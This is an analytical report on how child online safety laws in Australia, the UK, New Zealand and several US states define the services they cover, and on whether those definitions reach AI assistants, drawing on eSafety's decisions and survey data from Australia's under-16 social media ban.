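# How child online safety laws define what they cover, and whether the definitions fit AI assistants

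## How a law decides which services it covers

Child online safety laws require companies to protect the children who use their online services. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The United Kingdom passed a broader law, the Online Safety Act, in 2023. The UK will also raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 on 26 May 2027, under regulations that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Childhood first* (2026). The European Union, New Zealand, Canada, Brazil and several American states have passed or proposed their own laws.

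Each of these laws has to define the services it covers. Legislators wrote many of the definitions with feeds, forums and video sites in mind. Children now also talk to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which do not fit neatly into any of those categories, and it is often unclear whether the existing definitions cover them.

### Scope and duty

A child safety law must define which services it covers (its scope) and what those services must do (the duty). The phrase "social media ban" combines the two, but a company can dispute either one separately.

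The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* puts its definition of covered services and the duty on their providers in neighbouring sections. Section 63C defines an "age-restricted social media platform" but imposes no duty. Section 63D requires providers of such platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The penalty for failing to do so is up to A$49.5 million, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*. A company can argue that its age checks satisfy section 63D, or that it runs a messaging app and so falls outside the definition in section 63C. If the second argument succeeds, the duty doesn't apply and the quality of its age checks is irrelevant.

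A law can be specific or general about which services it covers, and also about what they must do. Legal theorists discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. Australia's minimum age law is fairly specific about which services it covers. It specifies the result they must achieve (no accounts for under-16s) but leaves the means open.

Australia's newer law, the Digital Duty of Care, is general on both counts. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), proposed covering social media, messaging apps, games, search engines, app stores, internet providers, device makers and many AI chatbots. All would have to maintain "effective systems and processes" against reasonably foreseeable serious harm. Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt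 foreseeable harms*). It still covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

A specific duty can also apply to either a narrow or a broad class of services. In its July 2026 response to the consultation *Growing up in the online world*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to require AI chatbots to impose regular breaks on users under 18, but to exempt chatbots typical of business or customer service settings. The UK's planned restrictions on livestreaming and on contact with strangers are just as specific about what services must do, but the government intends them to apply to every service with those functions, unless it accepts that a service can manage the risk safely.

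One law can also give the same companies duties that cover different groups of users. New Zealand's Online Safety Bill has an age-checking duty that concerns under-16s. It also requires a written risk assessment, reviewed every year, that covers every user under 18, whether or not they have an account, as MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *What the Online Safety Bill means for digital platforms* explains. We can therefore learn little about how much a service must do just from knowing that the law covers it.

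### From named products to foreseeable harm

"Technology-specific" and "function-based" laws are better thought of as two ends of a range, though policy debates often treat them as a choice between opposites. At the specific end, a law can name an individual service, as section 63C allows the Australian minister to do through legislative rules. Slightly less specifically, a law can name a kind of product, such as social media or companion chatbots (AI chatbots that simulate a personal relationship).

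A category name such as "social media" seldom does much by itself to determine which services a law covers. In its March 2026 consultation paper, *Growing up in the online world*, DSIT conceded that "there is no straightforward definition of 'social media'". Drafters therefore define the named category with tests, or use tests without naming a category.

Under a **purpose test**, coverage depends on what a service is mainly or significantly for. An Australian platform can be in scope if "the sole purpose, or a significant purpose" of the service is to enable social interaction between two or more users. Advertising and the revenue from it do not count as purposes, so a social network cannot argue that its purpose is to sell advertisements.

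A **feature test** asks whether a service has certain design features. Australia added one to its purpose test in March 2026. To be covered, a platform must now also have a "recommender feature", a "logged-in feature" or both, according to Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions*. A recommender feature selects material for a user based on that user's account. The term "logged-in feature" covers endless feeds, displays of likes, and posts that disappear after a time.

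Under a **service-type test**, coverage depends on how content reaches the user. Section 3 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one on which content that a user generates, uploads or shares "may be encountered by another user". A service that makes this possible qualifies even if no one shares anything, and however small a part of the service such content makes up. A search service is one that "is, or includes, a search engine".

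An **audience test** depends on whether children are likely to use the service, regardless of what its makers intended. The British phrase is "likely to be accessed by children", which Bird & Bird's *Online Safety Act 2023 index* (2024) uses to identify a class of regulated services.

Under a **harm test**, coverage depends on whether a service poses a risk of injury, but this test rarely decides scope alone. Under the UK Act, a service with few British users is still covered if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents "a material risk of significant harm" to them. In Australia, the minister may name a service in the rules only if satisfied that this is reasonably necessary to minimise harm to under-16s.

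Under a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users), almost every service is in scope, and the harm test mainly determines what each must do. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* reports that the September 2026 draft of Australia's law required providers to identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks". Drafters who leave the range of services open still have to limit the harms the law covers. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), pointed out that the draft framed a "safe online environment" as protection from harmful content and conduct, so the duty was unlikely to extend in practice to risks such as damage to elections.

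Purpose and feature tests are more technology-specific, while audience and harm tests are more function-based. The service-type test is harder to place because it is more or less neutral about technology for websites where people post things, but less so for products whose content comes from neither another user nor a search index.

Actual definitions combine these tests. The UK regulations of December 2026 start with the type of service, which must let users view content from other users. The service must also have either an infinite feed, or other persuasive features such as displayed likes together with a prominent ability to interact with other users. The government intends to exempt some services, including educational and health platforms, messaging apps, and services that people use primarily for listening to music.

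### Catching too much and too little

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers services that do not pose the problem the law addresses, and under-inclusive when it misses services that do. Suppose a legislature wants to stop strangers from contacting young children, so it bars under-13s from any service where users can share content with each other. This ban would be over-inclusive because it would cover LEGO Play. Children share their creations there, but DSIT describes an app with no direct messaging, where moderators review each creation before it goes live and parents set the permissions. If the legislature narrows the ban to "social media", it may no longer cover LEGO Play, but it would be under-inclusive because it would also miss an online game that pairs a ten-year-old with unknown adults. DSIT lists this kind of pairing among the riskier functions and notes that it is often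 a normal part of play.

Legislators usually deal with over-inclusion by writing a wide definition and then exempting some services. When Australia's bill was before Parliament in 2024, the Department of Infrastructure acknowledged in its *Social media minimum age and age assurance trial fact sheet* that the definition "casts a wide net". The government proposed to exempt messaging, online games, education and health services, and YouTube. The rules that the minister made in July 2025 exempted all of these except YouTube, and added an exemption for professional networking.

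When a definition covers too few services, the problem is harder to see from the law itself, because children can move to the ones it misses. The children's charity NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation, which works on suicide prevention, warned DSIT that age limits on a handful of popular services could push children into less regulated spaces. General definitions have a less obvious drawback. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) recorded a concern within the Australian government that providers of low-risk services might moderate content more strictly than anyone intended, or feel bound by a law they had not thought applied to them.

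### Why general-purpose assistants are awkward

A general-purpose assistant is an AI chatbot that can do many tasks rather than one built for a single task. In one afternoon, a fourteen-year-old might ask the same assistant to explain fractions, check whether the buses are running, play a detective in a story, and talk through a falling-out with a friend. If the assistant can operate a web browser, it might then fill in a form on another company's site. Respondents to DSIT's consultation described children turning to chatbots for learning, creativity and emotional support. Close to two thirds of British 9–17-year-olds use chatbots.

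The tests above work best when their results for a service are stable. An assistant's significant purpose changes with the conversation. Its features and service type can be observed, but they depend on what the company has switched on, and a software update can quickly change that.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it enables sharing between users, searches the live internet or can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these and answers only from its underlying model is outside the Act. According to *Overview of regulated services*, by the UK's online safety regulator Ofcom, a service that is both a user-to-user service and a search service must meet the legal requirements of both. Parliament has since given ministers a power to extend the Act to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules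 under new laws* describes. The power concerns illegal content and the use of AI to commit serious offences, and leaves other risks to children to other rules.

Seven example services, the test services, bring out where definitions strain:

1. **An assistant with one user and no web access.** Everything the child reads comes from the model.
2. **The same assistant with web search.** It can now bring in pages that other people wrote.
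3. **The same assistant with group chats or a feed of shared creations.** Users can now encounter one another's content, even if most of them never open the feed.
4. **A site where users publish characters for others to talk to.** One user writes the character's description, and the model writes the lines that another user reads. It is debatable whose content those lines are.
5. **An assistant inside a messaging app.** Australia exempts services whose sole or primary purpose is messaging. A law then needs some way to decide whether the assistant shares in its host's exemption.
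6. **A school tutor.** Many legislatures want to spare educational tools. England's Department for Education has product standards that bar tutors from using emotion-simulating language, but a tutor may run on the same kind of model as the first assistant.
7. **An agent that reads and posts on social media for a child.** An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The Australian issues paper considers automated accounts mainly as a means of spreading harmful inauthentic activity. An agent that summarises a feed for one child, or posts in that child's name, is a different case.

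The first three could run on the same model. They might all give an identical reply to a child who describes self-harm, yet a service-type test can cover some of them and not others. The fourth and the sixth can affect a child very differently, but a test based only on technology could treat them alike.

### What it takes for a definition to survive

A scope definition still works for AI assistants if it covers the harm its drafters wrote it for, leaves out what they meant to leave out, and is clear enough for people to apply without guesswork. DSIT weighed similar concerns when it consulted on new restrictions: children moving to uncovered services, the burden on low-risk services, and clarity for parents, children, companies and the regulator. It also wanted a scope that could take in new services as they appear, which amounts to meeting the first two criteria over time.

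The need for clarity conflicts with the other requirements. A test such as "a significant purpose" can still apply as a product changes, but it leaves room for argument over what counts as significant. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asks companies to assess for themselves whether they are covered. By March 2026 it had published its view on twenty services, ten in scope and ten out, but the courts have the final say. A list of features is easier to check, but a company can more easily design its product to avoid it.

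The first criterion also needs care, because an assistant can harm a child in a way the drafters did not consider. DSIT singles out emotional dependence, which comes from the interaction itself and may involve no harmful content. The stated object of Australia's minimum age provisions is to reduce harm to under-16s "from certain kinds of social media platforms". Section 63C does not cover the first test service, even if a fourteen-year-old becomes dependent on it. That may well be a gap in Australian law, but it is not a failure of section 63C, which has a different purpose. The definition would fail if a social network could avoid it by putting an assistant in front of the feed, or if a homework helper became covered by adding a shared study group.

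## Laws that name social media

Australia was the first country to bar under-16s from social media accounts, and its ban has been in force for a year. Dozens of other countries and the European Union have since adopted similar bans or are working on them, according to Smalley's *Under pressure from Australia* (2026). The Australian case is worth studying in detail because the regulator has had to apply the law's definition to services as different as Reddit, Roblox and GitHub, and because it surveyed children before and after the ban began.

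### What section 63C requires

Section 13 of Australia's Online Safety Act defines a "social media service" by its sole or primary purpose. When the Parliament of Australia later added a minimum age for social media, it adapted that definition to require only a significant purpose. A service can therefore be an "age-restricted social media platform" under section 63C without being a "social media service" under section 13.

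As enacted in December 2024, section 63C had three main conditions, and a service had to meet all of them:

1. The sole purpose of the service, or a significant one, is "to enable online social interaction between 2 or more end-users".
2. End-users can "link to, or interact with, some or all of the other end-users".
3. End-users can "post material on the service".

The linking and posting conditions exclude few services, since most sites with a comment section meet both. Companies have mostly argued about purpose instead. Sharing material for social purposes counts as social interaction, but business interaction does not. Section 63C sets no threshold for how large a purpose must be to count as "significant".

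The government gave some guidance on this in July 2025, when the communications minister made rules exempting certain services. The Australian Government's accompanying *Explanatory Statement* (2025) says the regulator should look at a service's features, how they influence behaviour, and what people actually use the service for, and give less weight to the company's own account of its purpose.

### Exemptions that depend on purpose

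The July 2025 rules exempt eight classes of service: messaging, email and calls; online games played with others; information about products, such as reviews and technical support; professional networking; education; health; communication between schools and families; and communication between health providers and patients. A service qualifies for one of the last two exemptions if such communication is a significant purpose of the service. For the other six, the exempt activity must be its sole or primary purpose.

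This makes it easier for a service to meet the definition than to qualify for an exemption. A video-sharing platform that adds private messages can't claim the messaging exemption, because messaging is not its primary purpose. But a multiplayer game with a significant social purpose can still be exempt if its primary purpose is playing the game.

The Australian Government wanted to reduce harms such as compulsive use, lost sleep and social isolation, and it justified exempting messaging services because it considered these harms less common there. For games, it cited age classifications and parental controls. These grounds are reasonable if the concern is compulsive use, but less convincing if it is an adult stranger contacting a child.

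The limits of the messaging exemption are also unclear. The government advised that messaging is unlikely to be the primary purpose of a service with public chat rooms or public forum channels. Yet the eSafety Commissioner's office, eSafety, lists Discord as outside the definition in its *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs*. That looks like a generous application of the rules, because much of the activity on Discord takes place in group channels.

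### YouTube and the comparison with television

The government originally meant to exempt YouTube by name. Before the rules existed, one company told eSafety in a letter that the definition was "very broad" and would probably include Snap and YouTube, despite ministers' comments suggesting otherwise (eSafety, *LOG 123 Document Set*, 2025). A March 2025 draft of the rules had a separate section for exempting particular services (eSafety, *LOG 156 Document Set*, 2026). During consultation, critics objected that naming YouTube there would distort competition.

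In June 2025, eSafety (2025) advised the minister to take YouTube out of the draft and to avoid naming any platform, because technology and the risks of individual services change quickly. The government accepted this advice. eSafety also suggested that the exemptions should reflect a service's risk as well as its purpose, and that the government might add one for lower-risk services suitable for young children. The government left both ideas to a later review of the law.

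YouTube argued publicly that it is a video library, increasingly watched on television screens, and not social media. This argument has some force under section 63C as enacted, because a child who watches a maths lesson on television is not interacting socially with anyone.

The Australian Government addressed the comparison only indirectly in its published reasons. A video platform with varied content does not qualify for the education exemption just because it includes history or science lessons. The government thought that YouTube Kids probably fell outside the definition because it "operates more like a video streaming service, without the same interactive features". It therefore accepted something close to the television argument for YouTube Kids, but not for the main service, where users can interact in more ways.

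It also pointed out that the law restricts accounts rather than viewing. Under-16s can still watch YouTube without logging in, and a parent or teacher can let a child use the adult's account.

The definition still does not fully match the harm. The government's list of harmful design features included personalised recommendations, endless feeds and autoplay, all of which a child can use for hours without interacting with anyone. YouTube arguably fits the government's description of the harm better than it fits the words "online social interaction". The 2026 change to a feature test brought the definition closer to the harm.

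### How eSafety decided the borderline cases

eSafety initially contacted 16 services, including some that people expected to be exempt, as Information Age's *WhatsApp, Roblox, more may be forced to ban under 16s* reported. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that her office had judged each service on its merits and had not compared them with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Australian eSafety Commissioner announces platforms covered by social media law*. Comparing them is still the easiest way to see what "significant purpose" has come to mean.

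Livestreaming services were fairly easy to classify. Kick completed eSafety's self-assessment and concluded that social interaction was a significant purpose of its service. *Twitch assessed as age-restricted social media platform* explains that eSafety reached the same conclusion about Twitch because it has features that encourage users to interact around livestreams.

In the same announcement, eSafety said Pinterest did not meet the definition. It accepted that Pinterest enables some social interaction, but thought people more commonly use it to collect images for inspiration. Pinterest had argued this in a letter that eSafety later released in its *LOG 169 Document Set* (2026). The company wrote that saving an image to a board works as a bookmark rather than a broadcast to followers. Pinterest also made profiles private for all users under 16 and had no livestreams or disappearing posts.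 Yet in 2023 it had registered under the Online Safety Act as a social media service, explaining that this was the closest category available at the time.

Reddit made a similar argument and lost. In its self-assessment, in the same documents, it said its purpose was sharing knowledge and interaction between users was "merely incidental". It reported that 55% of its daily Australian users in the second quarter of 2025 were logged out, and so unable to post, comment or vote. It also claimed the exemption for product information, because about 40% of posts mention products or brands.

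Neither figure is decisive, because a service can have more than one significant purpose, and 45% of daily users were logged in. People on Reddit share knowledge largely through conversation, whereas a Pinterest user can get most of the benefit alone. The government had already explained that the product exemption does not cover forums where people mainly discuss news, entertainment and other subjects as well as products. Reddit has challenged the law in the High Court. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that legal challenges were due for hearings in November.

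Programmers use GitHub to write code together, so they interact and post material there. But GitHub wrote to eSafety that the regulator's enforcement team had said collaborating on code is not "online *social* interaction". In a November 2025 letter, included in its *LOG 159 Document Set* (2026), eSafety confirmed its view that GitHub was outside the definition. It encouraged GitHub to reassess itself whenever it added a social feature or noticed people using the site differently. Valve, which runs the games store Steam, received much the same letter.

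eSafety also placed Roblox, a games platform with chat, outside the definition, and this is the hardest result to defend on safety grounds. Shortly before the ban began, the head of the Australian Federal Police said that "sadistic men" were using Roblox to target young girls, according to AAP's *Reddit to be captured under social media ban for kids*. Inman Grant replied that "exemption does not mean a platform is absolutely safe". Other Australian codes apply to Roblox, and in *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming* eSafety announced that it would test the company's safety commitments directly. Leaving out Roblox would be a serious gap if the minimum age law were meant to prevent grooming. It is easier to justify in a law aimed mainly at compulsive use, though games can be compulsive too.

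### Applying the definition to AI assistants

An assistant with one user per conversation and no web access falls outside section 63C, however many people use it. The law requires interaction between end-users, and each conversation has only one. Nothing in section 63C makes the model an end-user, and on an ordinary reading the model is part of the service. The assistant also fails the linking condition, because a child using it has no "other end-users" to interact with.

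The words "2 or more end-users" therefore exclude a chatbot, even if a child treats it as a friend. eSafety's officials seem to have read the law similarly. In a January 2026 brief for parliamentary hearings, released in eSafety's *Log 201 Document Set* (2026), they prepared an explanation of why generative AI services weren't included, which began by referring to the definition in the Act.

This exclusion has little to do with whether the harms overlap. eSafety (2025) understood one of the law's aims to be reducing children's exposure to harmful material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. AI assistants can also produce such material.

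Adding web search does not change this, because although the assistant may quote a page that someone else wrote, the author and the child are not interacting through the assistant.

Group chats can change whether an assistant counts as social media, even if the model and its answers stay the same. Once two children can talk to each other and to the assistant in the same conversation, the service meets the linking and posting conditions. The remaining condition is that social interaction is a significant purpose of the service. By analogy with Pinterest, it probably isn't if only a few users ever open a group chat. It probably is if teenagers start using the assistant mainly as a place to meet their friends, even if the company still markets it as a productivity tool.

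A company in that position might claim the messaging exemption, which covers services that mainly enable "end-users to communicate by means of messaging". Typing to a chatbot resembles messaging, but a regulator would have good reason to reject the claim if most of the messages went to a model, because the exemption was meant to protect children's contact with family and friends. A feed of shared images or stories would be riskier for the company than group chat, because it would also be more likely to satisfy the feature test added in 2026.

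A site where users publish characters for others to talk to is harder to classify. Writing and publishing a character counts as posting material, and section 63C treats sharing material for social purposes as a form of social interaction. But a child might spend most of their time on the site in private conversation with the model. If eSafety followed its reasoning on Pinterest, it could find that interaction between users was only a minor purpose. Busy comment sections and follower counts would be evidence against that finding. The definition could therefore cover the site because of its comments, without taking account of the private conversations, which may be what worries parents most.

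When a company builds an assistant into another product, whether the law restricts a child's access to it depends on that product. If the same assistant appears in WhatsApp and Instagram, a 14-year-old can lawfully have a WhatsApp account and use the assistant there. But Instagram has to take reasonable steps to stop that child from having an account, and so from using the assistant through one.

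A school tutoring chatbot that talks to one pupil at a time is outside the definition for the same reason as any other one-to-one chatbot. If it adds a shared study group, it can rely on the education exemption, because the government expected exempt services to include discussion forums and collaboration between pupils. A general-purpose assistant that adds the same study group would have a weaker case for the exemption because, although many children use it for homework, education is not clearly its primary purpose.

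The agent that reads and posts on social media for a child is probably not covered either, because it has one user and acts on someone else's platform. The platform must still try to prevent the child from having an account. But the agent could summarise public posts without logging in, or work through a parent's account with the parent's permission. The law already allows children to do both themselves, so the agent mostly adds convenience.

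Section 63C handles the two failures described earlier reasonably well. A social network can't avoid the definition by putting a chatbot in front of its feed, because purpose depends on how people use the service. A dedicated homework tutor does not become social media by adding a study group. The definition is much less predictable for a general-purpose assistant that keeps gaining social features, because the company may learn that the assistant is covered only after its users' habits have changed.

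The UK's regulations of December 2026 treat some of these cases differently, because their main test depends on a service's type and features and doesn't mention purpose. YouTube's comparison with television and Reddit's claim that interaction is incidental would both matter little under that test, although purpose would matter for the planned exemptions. The regulations would still not cover a one-to-one assistant, because it shows the child nothing from another user.

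### What has happened since the ban began

Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. eSafety's March 2026 compliance update records that they had blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. Meta later reported removing 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts during the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

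These numbers are hard to interpret because many children have several accounts, some of the accounts were inactive, and a child who loses one can open another. eSafety warned against using the totals to judge whether platforms were complying.

Surveys are more informative. Between 19 January and 2 February 2026, eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. The share who said their child had an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3% after it. But among parents whose child had an Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok account before the ban, about seven in ten said the child still had it.

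eSafety's main study asks the children themselves. It recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 before the ban and plans to follow them for two years. The first results, in *Early days, early insights* (2026), compare answers from the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, at two points. Of these, 467 were aged 13 to 15 at the follow-up.

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
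| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Used YouTube in the past four weeks | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Account ownership fell by less than parents reported. The two surveys covered different ages, but parents may also have known less about their children's social media use than they thought. By the follow-up, a third of parents whose children had used social media in the past month were unaware of it, up from 23.3%.

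About 13% of the children had an account before the ban and none afterwards, but most of them (10% of the whole sample) still used a restricted platform without an account of their own. The other 3% had stopped. Children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% thought the ban had not affected them.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the time of year or of children growing older. Account ownership normally rises with age, so the drop could understate the ban's effect. eSafety also enforces the law, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

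There is some evidence that children moved to services outside the definition. Use of Pinterest rose, as did the frequency of messaging and gaming. But use of Reddit, which the ban covers, also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%. Girls used messaging services more often while using social media as much as before, so they don't seem to have simply replaced one with the other. Downloads of several smaller apps also surged around 10 December but then fell. According to eSafety, Bluesky had 1,571 downloads in the first week of December and 136 in the last two weeks of the month. The regulator thought that small apps had failed to keep new users because too few of the users' friends were there.

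eSafety found no statistically significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is only weak evidence that social media bans don't push children towards AI. So few children had stopped using social media by March that there was little spare time to fill. The survey also combined homework assistants and companion chatbots in a single question, so a shift from one to the other would not have shown up. A better test will come if platforms start removing most under-16s.

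### Bad definitions and bad age checks

Most of the ban's disappointing results so far have little to do with section 63C. Surveyed children most often kept accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, which are all on eSafety's list of covered services. Among the 357 children who still had an account at the follow-up, 50.2% gave as a reason that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% that their account already listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% mentioned using a VPN, which can disguise a user's location.

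eSafety's compliance update describes how some of these checks failed. At least one platform invited children who had already declared that they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. Some platforms used facial age estimation, which is least reliable close to the 16-year threshold, and some allowed ten or more attempts. Parents who reported their own children could face a demand for a lawyer's letter. A better definition of social media would fix none of this.

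Parliament chose to restrict accounts, so viewing without an account would remain a problem even if every age check worked perfectly. On YouTube, for example, account ownership fell by about ten percentage points, but the fall in use was too small to be statistically significant.

The failures that do come from the definition are harder to measure. They include any harm to children on Roblox, Discord or Pinterest that happens because the ban doesn't apply there, and any harm from one-to-one chatbots. The surveys so far show some growth in the use of services outside the definition, but not whether children are worse off as a result.

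The government has concentrated on enforcement. In June 2026 it announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). eSafety had hoped to decide by mid-year whether to act against any of the five platforms it was investigating, but in December Smalley reported that the investigation was still under way.

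## Laws that name design features

A feature test avoids much of the argument over what a service is for, because anyone can open an app and scroll to see whether the posts run out. Australia uses its feature test alongside a purpose test. The UK and New Zealand have since proposed definitions that rely more on features.

### Australia's list

The first branch of the Australian rule, the recommender feature, is broad. According to eSafety's *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform*, it covers recommendations based on any information associated with a user's account, including what the service has inferred from the user's behaviour. It applies even if the user is logged out.

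The second branch is the logged-in feature, which a service has if it offers any of the following:

- **an endless feed**, which has or appears to have no end-point, including one that adds posts when the user reaches the bottom or swipes down to refresh
- **feedback**, which tells users how many people have viewed or engaged with their account or posts
- **time-limited content**, such as stories, disappearing messages and livestreams.

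Clayton Utz notes that a feature counts even if it is off by default, but that the second branch applies only if users need an account to reach at least one of the three features. A platform could therefore stop its endless feed from meeting this condition by letting people use the feed without an account. This wouldn't help most platforms much, because they also use account information to recommend posts, and users need an account to see the likes on their own posts.

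The Minister for Communications' *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools* gives a reason for each feature: recommendations deliver "constant dopamine hits", likes create pressure to seek approval, and stories make children check apps for fear of missing out. The minister, Anika Wells, also complained of "persistent notifications", but the rule lists neither these nor autoplay. eSafety's guidance mentions both only as evidence that a service has a social purpose.

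The new rule changed none of eSafety's published conclusions about individual services. It probably matters more to services that the regulator has never looked at. For example, a hobby forum with numbered pages and no likes can now conclude that it isn't covered without having to argue about its purpose.

The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) as no longer in force after 12 August 2026. This is probably routine, since Australian amending instruments normally lapse once their changes become part of the rules they amend.

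### Similar features, different logic

The British and New Zealand definitions use much the same features, but join them together differently. The UK column below follows the government's announcement of 7 December 2026, and the New Zealand column covers the first of the two categories in the bill introduced in August. (The second is for AI companions.)

| | Australia | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
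|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting conditions** | Social interaction is a significant purpose AND users can link to or interact with others AND users can post | Users can view content from other users | Users can exchange digital content |
| **Features** | Account-based recommender OR endless feed OR feedback OR time-limited content | Infinite feed OR (persuasive features AND a prominent ability to interact) | Personalised recommendations OR continuous feed OR likes, reactions or view counts OR time-limited content |
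| **Then remove** | Exempt services | Exempt services | Exempt services |

The government's examples of persuasive features are likes, stories and recommender algorithms. In the UK these alone are not enough for a service to be covered, because users must also have a prominent ability to interact. In New Zealand any one of them is enough if users can exchange content. An infinite feed is enough in both countries.

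A hypothetical website lets enthusiasts upload photographs of old railway stations. It has no likes, comments or recommendations, but it loads more photographs as the visitor scrolls. The site would meet the main British test and probably the New Zealand one. In Australia, its owner could argue, as Pinterest did, that people come to see pictures rather than to interact with each other. If the owner split the photographs into numbered pages, the site would probably fall outside all three definitions.

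New Zealand's version may not become law in this form. It was a government bill, but MinterEllisonRuddWatts reported in August that two coalition partners, ACT and New Zealand First, did not support it. Labour supported it in principle but wanted a select committee to examine it before the November election.

### How the UK moved away from purpose

The British government originally planned a different test. The September update of DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) said that the UK planned "to use the same model for a social media ban as Australia". *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reported that on 2 November a minister told MPs the ban would cover user-to-user platforms "whose purpose is to enable online interaction", that let users post, and that have an algorithm. Five weeks later, the main test no longer included purpose.

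DCMS expects the regulations to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom will publish the official list in May 2027. In Australia, eSafety has placed Discord and Pinterest outside that country's definition.

The argument that worked for Pinterest in Australia makes no difference under the British test, because Pinterest's images come from other users and its feed doesn't end.

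Discord is harder to classify. It organises conversation into channels, so it is more likely to be covered because of its persuasive features and interaction. It must also fall outside the UK's messaging exemption. New Zealand's bill exempts services that are mainly for person-to-person messages. MinterEllisonRuddWatts lists Discord among the services this exemption is meant to benefit, but warns that its large community spaces make it doubtful that Discord qualifies. The countries therefore seem to disagree more about whether Discord is a messaging app than about its features.

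Kleinman (2026) reports in *The UK social media ban for under-16s starts on 26 May* that the government estimates around 200 services could meet the British criteria, far more than the eleven named platforms. Smith notes that the culture secretary had suggested the ban might extend to online marketplaces with messaging. The December wording makes that plausible, because listings for second-hand clothes are content from other users, and a shopper can often scroll through them endlessly. Australia's purpose test handles this case more neatly, because eSafety's guidance treats a marketplace with product reviews as a place for business.

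The UK still has to consider what a service is for, but it now does so when applying the exemptions rather than the definition, so the question will arise for fewer services. DCMS gives Duolingo, Strava and Spotify as examples of services that children will still be able to use. Strava is an exercise app with features much like those of a social network, including a feed of other people's runs and rides and "kudos", which work like likes. If Strava is outside the ban, this is because the government regards it as a health service.

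### American "addictive feeds"

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both passed in 2024, focus on personalisation. In broad terms, both define an addictive feed as one that recommends, selects or prioritises media from other users based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. They cover a service if such a feed is a significant part of what it offers.

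Under both laws, a feed is not addictive if it shows only posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow and does not use other personal information to rank them. Search results and private messages can also be exempt. A chronological feed of followed accounts is therefore not addictive under these laws, even if it never ends. The same feed would meet the Australian, British and New Zealand feature conditions.

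The American laws also impose a different duty on companies that use the feature. Broadly, a company may not show an addictive feed to someone under 18 without a parent's consent, but the child can keep the account and see a plainer feed. Companies have challenged these laws in court on free speech grounds.

Some of the newer British and Australian rules work in this second way. The UK government plans to introduce regulations by May 2027 that will switch off autoplay and impose overnight curfews by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. Sinha (2026) reported in *Australia's draft digital duty-of-care law targets social-media algorithms* that Australia's September draft duty of care law would have let social media users choose whether recommended content appears in their feeds.

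A company can comply with the American laws by changing the feed for children and leaving adults' feeds alone. Under the Australian minimum age law, a platform that hides its endless feed from under-16s remains in scope because it still has one. To fall outside the law, it would have to remove the feature for everyone.

### An escape route, or the point of the law?

A platform that drops the listed features is no longer covered by the UK ban. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) gives the example of replacing an infinite feed with a simple one. The government seems to have intended this, though it can look like a loophole. According to *Britain's sweeping social media ban for under-16s to begin in May 2027* (CNA, 2026), platforms will have to "change designs or introduce age checks".

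There is a good case for offering that choice. If endless feeds are the main problem, a platform that removes its feed protects every child who uses it, including the 12-year-old who lied about their age and the 17-year-old who is too old for the ban. Nobody has to upload a passport or scan their face, and children keep whatever was good about the platform. On this view, an age limit is the worse option, meant for companies that refuse to redesign.

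The government's reasons for the ban go beyond these features. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said she wanted to protect young people from platforms "where adults are able to exploit or groom them". Grooming and bullying can both happen on a site without an endless feed. A platform that redesigns its feed but still lets strangers message children may therefore escape the ban while keeping one of the dangers that justified it. The UK is relying on its separate restrictions on stranger contact and livestreaming to deal with this, so the case for letting platforms avoid the ban through redesign depends quite heavily on those restrictions working.

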